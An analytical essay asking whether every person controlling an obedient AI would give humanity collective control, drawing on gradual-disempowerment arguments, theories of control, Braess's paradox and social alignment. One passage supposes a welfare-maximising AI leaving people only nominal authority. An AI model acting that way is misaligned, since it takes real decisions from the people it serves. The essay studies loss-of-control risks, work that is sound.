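# Why individual control of AI need not give humanity collective control

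## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) has mostly concerned whether an AI system does what the person or organization operating it wants, and whether they can stop it when it does not. A different question is whether people could collectively decide where the technology takes them, even if every person and organization had an AI that faithfully followed instructions.

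Take a country in which every household has an AI that manages its money, compares schools and argues with the landlord. Every firm has one that sets prices, designs products and chooses staff. The finance ministry has one that drafts the budget. All of these systems obey. A parent can overrule a recommendation, a chief executive can reverse a pricing decision, and a minister can switch the system off. Suppose also that most citizens would like human beings to stay in charge of surgery, teaching and the courts. A hospital whose competitors have a safer machine surgeon may automate all the same, and its AI will carry out the change on instruction. Patients pick the safer hospital, and their AIs make the booking. After twenty years of such choices the country could have an arrangement that few of its citizens would have chosen, although no AI ever disobeyed anyone. (It would also have safer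 surgery, which is one reason people disagree about how much there is to regret.)

The surgeon example comes from David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, in an interview that the careers organization 80,000 Hours published in January 2026. He argues that competition can push people to automate a role even when everyone would prefer to keep humans in it, because anyone who holds out looks irresponsible.

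Everybody could soon have an AI. In October 2026 CBS News, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, described new assistants from companies such as Meta, Google and OpenAI as arriving almost daily. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, had given reasons to expect something like this. Once a developer can make one powerful system serve one customer well, it has an economic reason to sell copies, and rival groups have a reason to imitate it. Outsiders will want a share in running the original, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis. If they are right, success with one AI and one user leads quickly to a world of many AIs and many users, and people will not have learned from that success how to organize such a world.

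### Principals, delegation and two kinds of control

A principal is the person or organization on whose behalf an AI acts. Delegation is handing a decision or task to an AI. Both terms are harder to apply to an organization than to a single user. Critch and Krueger allow an institution to count as one stakeholder if its members are sufficiently agreed and organized for an AI to treat it as one person, but they leave open when an institution meets that test. A ministry contains a minister and several thousand officials, and it acts in the name of millions of citizens. An AI that obeys "the ministry" obeys whichever of these people can give it orders, so calling the ministry the "principal" may obscure a disagreement about who is in charge.

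Intent alignment means that an AI is trying to do what its principal wants it to do. The term comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who explained it this way on the podcast AXRP (2021). His earlier essay *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) limits the definition to the AI's motives, leaving out its knowledge and ability. An AI that buys apples because it believes its principal likes them is aligned even if the principal prefers oranges. An aligned AI can also misread an instruction or fail to see that an action has a bad side effect. Christiano calls the definition extremely imprecise, because it is unclear what counts as an intention in a machine and even less clear what counts as "what the principal wants".

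For the question about humanity, it matters that intent alignment always refers to someone in particular. A landlord's aligned AI tries to do what the landlord wants, and takes the tenant's interests into account only as far as the landlord cares about them or has to respect them. Two AIs, each perfectly aligned with its own user, can therefore work against each other.

Individual control is a principal's ability to direct, correct and stop its own AI. It differs from intent alignment, because a principal might keep a hostile system safely locked up, or have a well-meaning assistant that acts too fast for anyone to correct. Collective control is, provisionally, humanity's ability to set, revise and reach goals for its shared future, though what that ability would consist of needs separate analysis. The aggregation gap is the possibility that every principal has individual control while humanity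 lacks collective control.

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes in what traders call the flash crash, which Critch and Krueger trace to the trading algorithms of competing firms. The crash shows that interacting automated systems can produce a result that none of their owners sought. It is only a partial example, because the programs were crude, it is debatable whether each did what its owner wanted, and prices recovered most of the loss the same day. It takes a longer argument to establish whether such systems could produce a lasting result that nobody sought, at the scale of a civilization.

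### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of that argument. It first circulated in January 2025 and then appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, a format for defending a view. Gradual disempowerment is the paper's term for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation, without a sudden takeover. The argument consists of six claims.

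They claim that economies, governments and cultures serve human preferences fairly well today, but that nothing in the nature of these systems guarantees it.

Their second claim is that the systems serve people because people influence them, both explicitly and implicitly. People exert explicit influence when they vote and choose what to buy. They also exert implicit influence, without anyone intending it, because institutions cannot function without human labour and thought. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. An employer has to offer terms that people will accept. An army needs soldiers who will follow its orders, and soldiers may refuse orders that would harm their families. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argues that Western governments have treated their citizens well for two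 or three centuries because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best recipe for growth.

The historical evidence for Duvenaud's account is weaker than its logic. Liberal democracy spread at about the time of the Industrial Revolution, which fits his account but also fits others. His own example of a population with no say, North Korea, counts partly against him, since that government depends on its people's labour and still does not serve them. So dependence on human work is not enough to give people influence. It may still limit how badly a ruler can treat them, which is enough for the argument.

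The third claim is that AI weakens both kinds of influence as it takes over work and decisions. The implicit kind is lost first, almost by definition. The six authors' summary for lay readers gives the example of a state that is funded mainly by taxes on AI profits and so has little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. The explicit kind then loses much of what made it effective. Consumers influence firms by spending money, which most people earn through wages, and wages may fall. Voters keep the vote, but Duvenaud expects them to find that every party promises human oversight and none has a workable way to slow automation while other countries press ahead.

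The fourth claim is that AI will also pursue existing bad incentives more effectively. Duvenaud's example is clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it, and producers know they are making it, but a producer who switches to long educational videos loses views. Giving each producer an aligned AI does not change this incentive, and the AI will be better than the producer at getting views.

The fifth claim is that trouble in one domain spreads to the others. People might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but companies that profit from replacing them can use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which brings them more wealth. A safeguard in one domain therefore comes under pressure from the other two.

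The sixth claim, the conclusion, is that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible and could end in extinction or something close to it, because human life needs land, energy and food on a large scale. This is the most speculative step. In the extracts that accompany Wiblin's summary of the interview, Duvenaud grants that he has no decisive account of why people could not go on collecting a small share of a vast machine economy forever. People might live comfortably for a long time first, and face serious danger only once land or power became scarce again. He compares humanity's position with that of the English aristocracy before industrialization, which owned the land, had the political connections and could see the factories going up, but still gained little of the new wealth. The comparison illustrates well how people with every formal advantage can lose influence, but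 it supports the final step less well because the new wealth went to other human beings.

None of the six claims requires an AI to disobey. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the drift can occur without any coordinated bid for power, while each system follows the local goals people have given it. They therefore conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient, and add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for what else to do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates the idea, saying that people may keep nominal authority but lose effective influence through ordinary competition, without any single misaligned act.

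The position paper argues for all this but contains no experiment that could show how strong implicit influence has been, and nobody has yet observed a modern society without it.

### Two questions to set aside

Whether anyone can make AI obey is a separate question, and the subject of most technical work on alignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that a large group of experts wrote for governments, treats loss of control as requiring both capable systems and a propensity in those systems to use their capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. The aggregation gap can arise without that propensity, so we assume from here on that every AI tries to do what its principal wants, is competent at it, and stops when told.

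The assumption is generous, and few people in this debate expect it to simply come true. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is partial gradual disempowerment, followed by a failure of alignment or a faster takeover. His 70 to 80 per cent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 therefore covers much more than the gap between individual and collective control. *The Veto Variable* also describes how people could lose real authority without any competition. A single AI with a correctly specified goal of human welfare may find it rational to leave people with authority in name only. That danger lies outside the present question, because with one AI there is nothing to aggregate.

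This report also sets aside whether a few people will use obedient AI to seize power. A successful coup would deprive humanity of collective control too, but its leaders would be in control, whereas in the case considered here perhaps nobody is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that one party's loss of control is not always another's gain, and that several parties can lose control at once. A government and its citizens could both end up deciding less than they used to.

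Duvenaud expects gradual disempowerment to weaken people's connection to the state, making a coup easier. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply to the argument, ranks gradual disempowerment far below coups and misaligned AI, partly because society can respond to gradual problems as they emerge, whereas clear signs of a takeover may come too late. That is a fair reason to work on the other dangers first. But it doesn't settle whether humanity would keep collective control, because it assumes society could still respond, which takes some of the same ability that gradual disempowerment is supposed to erode.

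### Three answers

One answer is that the gap is real and that closing it takes mechanisms beyond good personal AI. Kulveit and colleagues hold this view, as does the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz treats disempowerment as the baseline even after developers have aligned AI to its user and maker, because people will voluntarily grant it more and more power. The central reason for this view is that foreseeing a bad outcome does not enable anyone to avoid it alone. Duvenaud points to world wars, which people could see coming, and to companies that grow more bureaucratic although everyone inside them has watched it happen before.

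A more hopeful answer is that well-served individuals will close the gap between individual and collective control through markets, bargains and votes. Neither shareholders nor voters want to end up powerless. In the supposed world, each of them has a capable adviser that can forecast the drift towards powerlessness, explain it, and help to find and negotiate with others who would lose by it. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope. Critch and Krueger, who set out both an optimistic and a pessimistic view of coordination, give two supporting examples. States signed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and engineers govern the internet's protocols without a formal hierarchy. These successes support the hopeful answer less clearly than they seem to, because a treaty is itself a collective mechanism that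 somebody had to build.

The two camps disagree about which of two effects of obedient AI will happen faster. Obedient AI makes people better at pursuing immediate rewards, including harmful ones, but also better at noticing problems and coordinating against them. Duvenaud thinks it is not at all clear which effect will dominate. He also doubts that governments would allow citizens an AI that could organize effective opposition to them, though a government that withheld such AI would violate the assumption that everyone has one.

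The remaining answer rejects the worry, for either of two independent reasons. The first is that humanity never had collective control. Nobody chose the Industrial Revolution, for example, and AI cannot take away what people never had. The second is that people do not need collective control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contains the argument that human beings are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, that aligned AI could be better in all these respects, and that refusing to hand decisions over to it might be a grave mistake. Duvenaud accepts much of the first reason, since he thinks human control over states is already very weak, but he sees that weakness as grounds for worry. If votes and purchases were never people's main protection, then people have been relying on institutions' need for them, which AI would remove.

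## What it would mean for humanity to be in control

Whether humanity ever had control, and whether it could lose it, depends on what control means. Writers on AI risk have often left the word undefined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Ze Shen Chin and three colleagues, defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them, where a goal is a state of the world that one wants.

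People can get what they want without controlling it. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner does not control winning, because she could not reliably do it again. Control under this definition also requires more than command over a machine. Someone could direct an AI perfectly and still not get what they wanted it for, just as a farmer who cannot cook could go hungry after a good harvest.

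Control in this sense is always someone's control of a particular goal. Chin and colleagues express this with a function, f(g, s), which returns "yes" when the goal g is plausible and the system s (a tool, a staff, a set of institutions) can reliably reach it. Someone controls g if the function returns "yes" for at least one system available to them. A person or a country can therefore control one goal and not another, so the question "Is humanity in control?" has to specify a goal.

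### Four requirements and three scales

Anyone in control has to be able to set goals and replace them when circumstances change. For example, a tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can save the holiday by booking a later flight, but may lose it by insisting on the original plan.

Reaching a goal takes a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, turns on the heating if the room is too cold, and reads again. A government senses through statistics, decides in cabinet meetings and intervenes through laws. Its loop fails if the statistics are out of date or the law comes too late.

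The loop also needs enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it. Chin and colleagues take this requirement from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who called it requisite variety. A heater that copes with frost may fail in a blizzard, and a thermostat that takes one reading a year is useless however powerful the heater is. Capacity that the owner refuses to use also doesn't help. Elections have a similar limit. Opinion shifts all the time, but most countries vote only every few years, so a government can drift away from what people want between votes.

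Finally, the parts of a system must pursue compatible goals. If one manager keeps dismissing staff to cut costs while another keeps hiring to raise output, the company pays for both efforts without achieving either goal. Chin and colleagues also cite two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs reacted to each other until one book cost more than $23 million and could not be sold. This requirement matters most for the aggregation gap, because an owner's control over a pricing program does not make it compatible with anyone else's. Rules can make goals compatible, but they also limit what each part may do, so a group with strict rules may become less able to handle surprises.

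The four requirements apply at three scales: the individual, the coordinated group and humanity. A coordinated group, which could be a small firm or the whole international system, has parts with goals of their own, while an individual does not. Chin and colleagues argue that humanity differs from a coordinated group in kind as well as size. It has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no control loop that anyone designed, and its goals emerge from billions of people trading, arguing and imitating one another.

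That description is mostly right, but it fits awkwardly with two other claims in the paper. The paper credits the United Nations with acting on humanity's behalf when it set the Sustainable Development Goals, which are explicit objectives. It also treats the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals as a working loop at the scale of humanity. It might be more accurate to say humanity has a patchwork of partial loops, each serving a few goals.

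A more serious difficulty is that Chin and colleagues allow an observer to infer an entity's goals from its behaviour. They hold, for instance, that the field of mathematics has the goal of discovering truths, although the field never explicitly set it. But if humanity's goals are whatever its behaviour tends towards, humanity reaches them by definition, and a civilization that drifted into an arrangement everyone hated would count as being in control. Ruling that out requires an account of what people want that does not depend on what they end up with.

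### Three readings of the claim

"Humanity is in control of AI" could mean that each human controls their own AI. It could mean that outcomes would change if people's wishes changed. Or it could mean that humanity acts as a single agent, setting goals and pursuing them as a person or a firm does.

Suppose twenty shopkeepers on one street each have an obedient AI that manages their opening hours. Whatever the others do, a shop that opens on Sunday takes $300 more than it would if it closed, all of it from the other shops on the street. If all twenty closed, their customers would come on Saturday instead and no shop would lose anything. In the first year nobody minds working on Sundays, and all the shops open. By the second year every shopkeeper values a free Sunday at $200. Each AI correctly advises its owner that closing would leave them $100 worse off, and each owner tells it to stay open.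 Every shopkeeper has individual control, but all the shops still open on Sundays even though every shopkeeper's wishes have changed.

What happens on the street still depends partly on what the shopkeepers want, since the shops would close if a free Sunday were worth more than $300 to them. But that threshold depends on what a shop loses by closing alone, whereas the shopkeepers as a group would gain from closing if they valued a free Sunday at all. They could meet and agree to close, but they would then be getting what they want through the agreement, because controlling their own AIs had not been enough.

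Outcomes can also follow people's wishes without those people acting together as a single agent. If a city's residents lose their taste for steak and acquire one for noodles, steakhouses will close and noodle bars will open without anyone deciding this on the city's behalf. This works because each diner's choice has an effect without anyone else's cooperation. But the same residents may have no way to settle matters that they cannot choose individually, such as how fast the city should grow.

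Acting as one agent also doesn't guarantee that people's wishes count. A world government of twelve people could set goals and reach them efficiently while ignoring the wishes of the other eight billion. Collective control therefore requires at least that outcomes respond to what people want. Whether it also requires humanity to act as an agent depends partly on whether such a large and divided group can hold consistent goals, which is a separate problem.

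### Influence that gives direction

Humanity is not necessarily in control just because outcomes would change if people's wishes did. Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, retells an example from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. Someone who waves their arms in a busy junction influences the traffic but causes chaos, while a police officer who does the same controls the traffic, because the officer's influence gives it a pattern.

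In *Democratic control*, a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, Pettit (2013) applies this distinction to the state. People control a state to the extent that their influence pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. That influence must be effective, equal for every citizen, and independent of anyone else's willingness to go along with it. The distinction also applies to humanity, even though there is no world state to influence. The traders behind the flash crash all influenced share prices, but they did not push prices in any direction they wanted, separately or together.

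Pettit's demand for equal shares matters because "people's wishes" may be only some people's wishes. An essay on his theory on the technology ethics website IEET describes the problem of the sticky minority, a group that the majority consistently outvotes, such as a religious minority. Policy could follow the majority's wishes exactly while this group had no control over it. Most of humanity would be in the same position if the course of AI followed the wishes of people in the few countries that build it.

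Ingham shows that responsiveness can even be reversed, so that a citizen's change of mind in favor of a policy frees the government to abandon it. In Pettit's model of democracy, a government may choose only policies that comply with norms everyone accepts. Ingham imagines two citizens, three policies called x, y and z, and a government that likes z best and y least. Both citizens accept a norm of fair opportunity, which rules out z. Only the second accepts a norm of merit, which rules out x, so the government is free to choose x, and does. The second citizen objects. Then she drops both norms and adopts a stricter principle that permits only x. She now approves of the government's choice, but the citizens no longer share the norm of fair opportunity, so nothing prevents the government from switching to z, which she still rejects.

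Her change of mind did change policy, but for the worse by her own new standards. Ingham proves that popular control, as Pettit models it, will have this flaw in some circumstances unless a single citizen's attitudes alone determine policy. His theorem covers only one mechanism, government by shared norms, but it shows why a test of collective control has to check which way outcomes move.

Control also requires that people's influence continue. Pettit counts an assembly of citizens selected by lot as popular control, because people set it up expecting it to reflect what the population wants. The blog post *democracy setup and control* (2007) objects that once the assembly exists, the population has no further influence on it, and so does not strictly control what it decides. The same objection applies to an AI that surveyed everybody's values once and then governed by the results. It might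 suit people well for decades, but they would have no way to redirect it.

A stricter test is therefore whether an outcome would move towards what people newly wanted each time enough of them changed their minds. How many people are enough and how quickly the outcome must move vary from case to case, so control in this sense comes in degrees.

### Applying the test to the present

More than a billion people now have some individual control over AI, because they direct systems that mostly do as they are told. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted in late September 2026 by the polling centre AP-NORC. Asked about the pace of AI development in their country, 64 per cent said it was too fast and 8 per cent too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Majorities in both main parties thought it too fast, including 76 per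 cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans.

Directing an AI is evidently compatible with disliking where AI is going. A user can stop an assistant in the middle of a sentence, but that gives her no say in how soon its developer builds the next one. Even some of those who direct the developers want a slower pace. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that leaders of companies at the frontier are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump resists one for fear of giving China an advantage. If the company leaders mean it, they resemble the shopkeepers who would all like their Sundays off. (They may also expect regulation to hurt their competitors more.)

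But the poll does not show that the pace of AI is unresponsive to what people want. It recorded opinion in one country over five days, and the test depends on what would have happened if opinion had been different. Developers might be moving even faster if nobody objected, and governments may act after a delay, as they often do. Better evidence would come from following opinion and policy over several years, or from comparing countries where public opinion differs.

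People who think AI is developing "too fast" may also oppose a particular measure to slow it because of its drawbacks. Ortutay and Sanders report that most adults consider growing the economy highly important, and about half say the same of promoting innovation. The poll's questions about politicians give more direct evidence of a weak link between people's wishes and policy. According to Labow, 39 per cent trust neither party to do a good job on AI, a larger share than prefers either one. This measures only trust, though, and a party may respond to people who distrust it if it needs their votes.

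About eight in ten respondents said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but they may have meant different things by it. A respondent who wanted an off switch on her own assistant could have given the same answer as one who wanted voters to decide how far AI goes. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, compared 698 discussion threads from two new online communities, one for people who run AI agents and one about a social network on which agents talk to each other. Members of both talked about human control, but in the first community they mostly meant permissions, spending limits and ways to undo an agent's mistakes. In the second they were more concerned with whether to trust what agents say and who is responsible for it. The study is small, and a single analyst decided which theme each topic belonged to,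 but it gives some reason for caution in interpreting the survey result.

### Whether humanity ever had control

The computer scientist Edward A. Lee doubts that people ever directed technology. His essay *Are We Losing Control?* argues that technology develops through a Darwinian process in which humans supply the mutations, rather than through top-down design. In this process, technologies that spread well survive, whatever their designers intended. In an article for the website Rorotoko, Lee adds that the surviving technologies shape the people who go on to modify them, and that people who fear losing control of AI will not be reassured to learn that they may never really have had it. His later work *Are We In Control?* (2024) argues that even if every deliberate design decision were ethical, we would have little assurance against bad outcomes.

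Lee's point about design decisions supports the idea of an aggregation gap, since it describes good choices that do not add up to a good result. His point that technology shapes people is harder to deal with, because it threatens the test of whether outcomes match people's wishes. The two might match because the outcomes have changed the wishes. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. When researchers switched on the algorithmic feed, users' political attitudes shifted in a conservative direction, and they did not shift back after the users returned to a chronological feed. If the technology that people are supposed to steer can change what they want, a match between outcomes and wishes is poor evidence of control unless we also know where the wishes came from.

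Humanity could still have some control. *Are We Losing Control?* concludes only that humans have much less control than they think. People can also choose the direction of an evolutionary process. Dog breeders do not design dogs, but they decide which dogs reproduce. A society does something similar with technology, though less precisely, when it bans some products and subsidizes others.

Chin and colleagues reply to sceptics about control that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. A shepherd with a good dog moves the flock without controlling each sheep. A delivery company that loses a truck may still deliver the parcels. If control had to be total, nobody would ever have controlled anything, and the word would be useless. They give the same reply to social theorists who say that an outsider can disturb a complex system but never command it. They argue that someone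 who watches how a system behaves and adjusts its conditions until it reliably goes where they want is in control, even if they never issue an order.

On this view, humanity could lose its ability to achieve particular goals. It has achieved some, such as protecting the ozone layer, and failed at many others, such as avoiding war. AI could help humanity achieve more goals by giving people better information and more capacity to act on it. It could also put some goals out of reach if it took away the means by which people's wishes now affect states and firms. Chin and colleagues think the most important question about any such loss is whether people could recover from it. A society that makes a bad decision but can still notice and reverse it has lost much less than one that gives up that ability.

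Even if the sceptic is right that humanity has always had almost no control over its larger goals, humanity could still lose the chance to gain more. The subjects of an absolute monarch have no control over their state, but they might gain some by revolting. If the monarch acquired a guard that no revolt could defeat, they would lose that chance.

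## The inference from each person's control to everyone's control

If every AI has a person or an organization in charge of it, humanity may seem to be in control of AI almost by definition. The argument for this is short:

1. Some human, or some group of humans, controls each AI.
2. All AI activity is the activity of these AIs.
3. So humans together control all AI activity.
4. So humanity controls its trajectory.

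The argument goes wrong in moving from "each" to "together", because "Humans together control all AI activity" can mean two things. It can mean that somebody controls each thing an AI does, which follows from the premises only because it repeats them. It can also mean that humans as a group control the total, including how much AI activity there is and its combined effects. This second claim does not follow from the premises, but the conclusion needs it because humanity's trajectory depends on the total. In the case of the twenty shopkeepers, nobody decides whether the shops on the street open as a group on Sunday, even though each shop that opens has an owner who decided to open it.

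The final step is also weak, though less so. Controlling a tool does not guarantee the result, as with the farmer who cannot cook, and AI is only one of the things that will shape the future.

### Which properties carry over

The fallacy of composition is the mistake of inferring that a whole has a property because its parts have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of a team of excellent researchers, which may be a poor team if its members cannot work together.

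Some inferences from parts to wholes are valid. The mass of a machine is the sum of the masses of its parts, however they are arranged. Stability need not carry over in this way, since a tower of bricks can topple even if each brick would sit still on the floor. Nor does a whole have to be chosen by anyone just because each of its parts was. Nine guests at a shared dinner may each choose to bring a dessert without anyone having chosen a dinner of nine desserts.

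According to van Eemeren and Grootendorst, in *The fallacies of composition and division*, a property transfers safely from parts to a whole only if it is absolute, meaning that it does not depend on comparison with some standard, and does not depend on how the parts fit together. Greenness meets both conditions, so a pile of green peas is green. Lightness is not absolute. A combine harvester made entirely of aluminium parts is not a light machine, because people compare aluminium with other metals but harvesters with other machines. Edibility depends on how the parts are combined, since edible ingredients make an edible meal only if the cook combines them properly.

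Control appears to fail both. People judge an owner's control of one AI by a different standard from the one they apply to humanity's control of its future. Control also depends on structure, because the same shopkeepers with the same AIs can decide about Sunday opening if they have an agreement but not otherwise.

None of this proves that humanity would lack control. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst draw two figures, a triangle and a rectangle, each made of four triangles. Knowing that the pieces are triangles is not enough to tell which figure they form. In the same way, knowing that every AI obeys its principal is not enough to tell whether humanity is in control.

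Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes further and argues that alignment does not compose, so people must establish it again at each level of organization, from the single system to the group to society. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that alignment need not compose. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, conclude more cautiously that alignment does not compose "by default". Großmann also grants that none of the experiments on groups of AI agents established that each agent was perfectly aligned beforehand.

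The reverse mistake, the fallacy of division, is to infer that the parts have a property because the whole has it. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's example is an indecisive cabinet, which may consist entirely of resolute ministers who want different things. Anyone investigating a bad outcome in a world full of AI could make this mistake by assuming that some system must have disobeyed or some owner must have lost control, even though every system may have obeyed and every owner may have kept control. Großmann makes the related point that a harmful outcome is not enough to show that an AI was misaligned. He would judge a system against intentions that people fixed in advance, because almost any harm can be called "unintended" afterwards.

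Collective control does not imply individual control either. Humanity might agree on a worldwide limit to the use of AI in medicine and enforce it, while a patient had no say over the system that ranked her for a transplant. The two can even conflict, as when a city gains control over its traffic by closing its centre to cars, which takes an option away from every driver.

### A road that slows everyone down

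In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make every driver's journey longer. In the usual illustration, 4,000 drivers travel from the same starting point to the same destination, through either town A or town B. The route through A begins with a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and continues on a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. Drivers divide evenly between the routes, because if one were faster, some of them would switch to it. With 2,000 cars on each narrow road, everyone's journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

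Now the authorities build a link from A to B that takes almost no time to drive. The first driver to try it takes the narrow road to A, crosses to B, and takes the narrow road from there. She arrives in just over 40 minutes, almost 25 minutes sooner than before. Others copy her until all 4,000 drivers are using both narrow roads.

| Route | Before the link opens | After everyone uses the link |
|---|---|---|
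| Through A only | 20 + 45 = 65 minutes | 40 + 45 = 85 minutes |
| Through B only | 45 + 20 = 65 minutes | 45 + 40 = 85 minutes |
| Through A, across the link, through B | not available | 40 + 40 = 80 minutes |

Everyone now needs 80 minutes, and a driver who went back to an old route would need 85. Taking the link is each driver's best choice whatever the others do, because a narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with every car on it, and a wide road always takes 45.

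Every driver still controls their own car. The old routes are still open, and the link adds another. If each driver had a flawless AI to plan the journey, it would correctly recommend the link. All 4,000 want to arrive sooner, and each could save 15 minutes if they all agreed not to use the link.

The drivers could do slightly better still if only a few of them used the link each day. If 500 crossed it, they would need 45 minutes and the other 3,500 would need 67.5, for an average just under 65. The new road can therefore help, but the drivers lack a way to decide how many of them should use it and whose turn it is.

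The drivers had no collective control before the link opened either. They had a good result because of how the roads happened to run. This is a reason not to treat a good result under individual control as evidence that the result will survive when everyone's options change.

Real cities provide some support for the paradox. Traffic in Seoul sped up after the city removed an expressway, and Stuttgart's traffic did not improve after new road-building in 1969 until officials closed a section of the new road. But these cases don't isolate the effect of the road changes, since some people may have stopped making the journey. In the simplest models, where the delay on each road rises in a straight line with the number of cars, opening a new road can increase total travel time by at most a third. Nobody has established a similar limit for AI, so we can't infer much from the paradox about how large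 a loss to expect.

AI could create the same kind of problem. Großmann notes that people could always have sent a public body hundreds of comments or applications, but that the work involved discouraged them. AI removes most of that work. If every citizen had an AI that filed everything that might benefit them, officials could be unable to read any of it, and a consultation that everybody hoped to influence would stop working. Decisions about how much to delegate to AI may have the same structure.

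### Direct and social alignment

The idea that an AI can serve its user and still fail everyone else predates the debate about gradual disempowerment. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, objected that writers on alignment kept referring to "our" goals without specifying whose they meant. In their terms, an AI has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to other people. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

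Externalities account for the difference. An externality is an effect of someone's choice on others that the chooser neither pays for nor is paid for, such as the delay that each driver on the link causes the rest. Korinek and Balwit imagine that Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and that it also makes them more politically polarized. If Mark learns of this and carries on, social alignment has failed. If he is dismayed because he never wanted to polarize anyone, direct alignment has failed, since he gave the system too narrow a goal. The software and the harm are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell which failure had occurred by examining the software alone.

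Korinek and Balwit also describe an ideal case in which social alignment would be no harder than direct alignment. Society would need a complete ranking of all the relevant choices, and would itself have to create, operate and fully control the AI. The second requirement assumes collective control. They use this case as a benchmark and do not expect anyone to reach it. They also consider a perfectly altruistic operator who carries out society's wishes, but warn that the altruist would become a dictator as soon as those wishes changed or turned out to differ from what the altruist believed.

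Korinek and Balwit suggest that, in practice, society can rank only some choices. It may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. An AI is socially aligned if it does not contradict the rankings people share. Much of this could come about through what they call social alignment by extension, in which laws and customs bind the operator and so indirectly bind the AI. For example, a civilian may not kill people and so may not program a robot to do it. This works only if the operator obeys the rules and the AI obeys the operator. Korinek and Balwit therefore also favour imposing some rules directly on AI systems.

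*Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the distinction to support the claim that aligning one AI with one person is arguably not enough, because people's goals conflict. But the distinction does not fully solve the problem of getting from individual to collective control, because it applies to AI systems one at a time. If each driver's AI counted the delay it caused others as heavily as its own driver's delay, about 500 cars would use the link and the average journey would be as short as possible. Social alignment of each AI in this demanding form would therefore align the whole system. The weaker form that Korinek and Balwit think achievable might not, because a driver who takes an open road breaks no shared rule.

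### Four conditions for the inference

The inference from individual to collective control would be reasonable if four conditions held. The rest of the report tests them.

The inference requires that people's choices have no uncompensated effects on others, so that the combined outcome includes nothing imposed on anyone without agreement or payment. This condition is too strict if read literally. Korinek and Balwit point out that a company that improves its AI takes customers from its rivals, and that most societies allow this because consumers benefit. The condition should therefore cover only effects that people would not choose to permit, so someone has to decide which effects those are.

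For individual control to add up to collective control, human groups must also keep their share of influence. A pensioner may have an AI that obeys her perfectly, but it can do little for her if her savings become tiny relative to the rest of the economy. This can happen without anyone wronging her, simply because others grow richer faster. If most people end up in her position, individual control adds up to control by a minority. Korinek and Balwit's ideal case does not require that groups keep their share of influence. They discuss workers whom AI makes redundant, but mainly as people who will need an income.

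The inference holds only if people's goals can be combined coherently. If one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, it is unclear which of the three humanity would choose if it were in control.

Finally, someone must be able to see the aggregate and act on it. Korinek and Balwit's ideal meets this condition by making society the operator. The aggregate can be hard to see even when every piece of information about it is correct. Großmann cites research by Ensign and colleagues on software that sends police to the districts where officers have recorded the most crime. More patrols lead to more recorded crime, which leads to more patrols. The researchers showed that this loop can spiral out of control even if the records accurately reflect the crime rate wherever police go.

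These conditions can partly substitute for one another. A road authority that can count cars and charge a toll can reduce the delays that drivers cause each other, so externalities are less serious when someone can act effectively on the aggregate. Such an authority is less necessary where externalities are small.

### The reply that AI extends its user

Some alignment researchers think the gap between individual and collective control would close by itself. They regard a truly obedient AI as an extension of its user that leaves judgment to her and gives her more power to act on it. On this view, users who dislike the combined effect of everyone's AI use can fix it.

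The reply is right that the capacities of people today are a poor guide to what people with such help could do, but it assumes that someone can see the aggregate and act on it. The driver's AI may well help her see it, by calculating that everyone would save 15 minutes if they all avoided the link. But she directs only one car, and if she alone avoids the link, her journey takes 85 minutes instead of 80. To change the total, her AI would have to help her bring about an agreement or a toll that the other drivers would respect. Capable AI could make such agreements easier to find and enforce, or it could make each party better at holding out for more. The reply also assumes that users can agree on what it would mean to fix the aggregate, which is the condition about combining goals.

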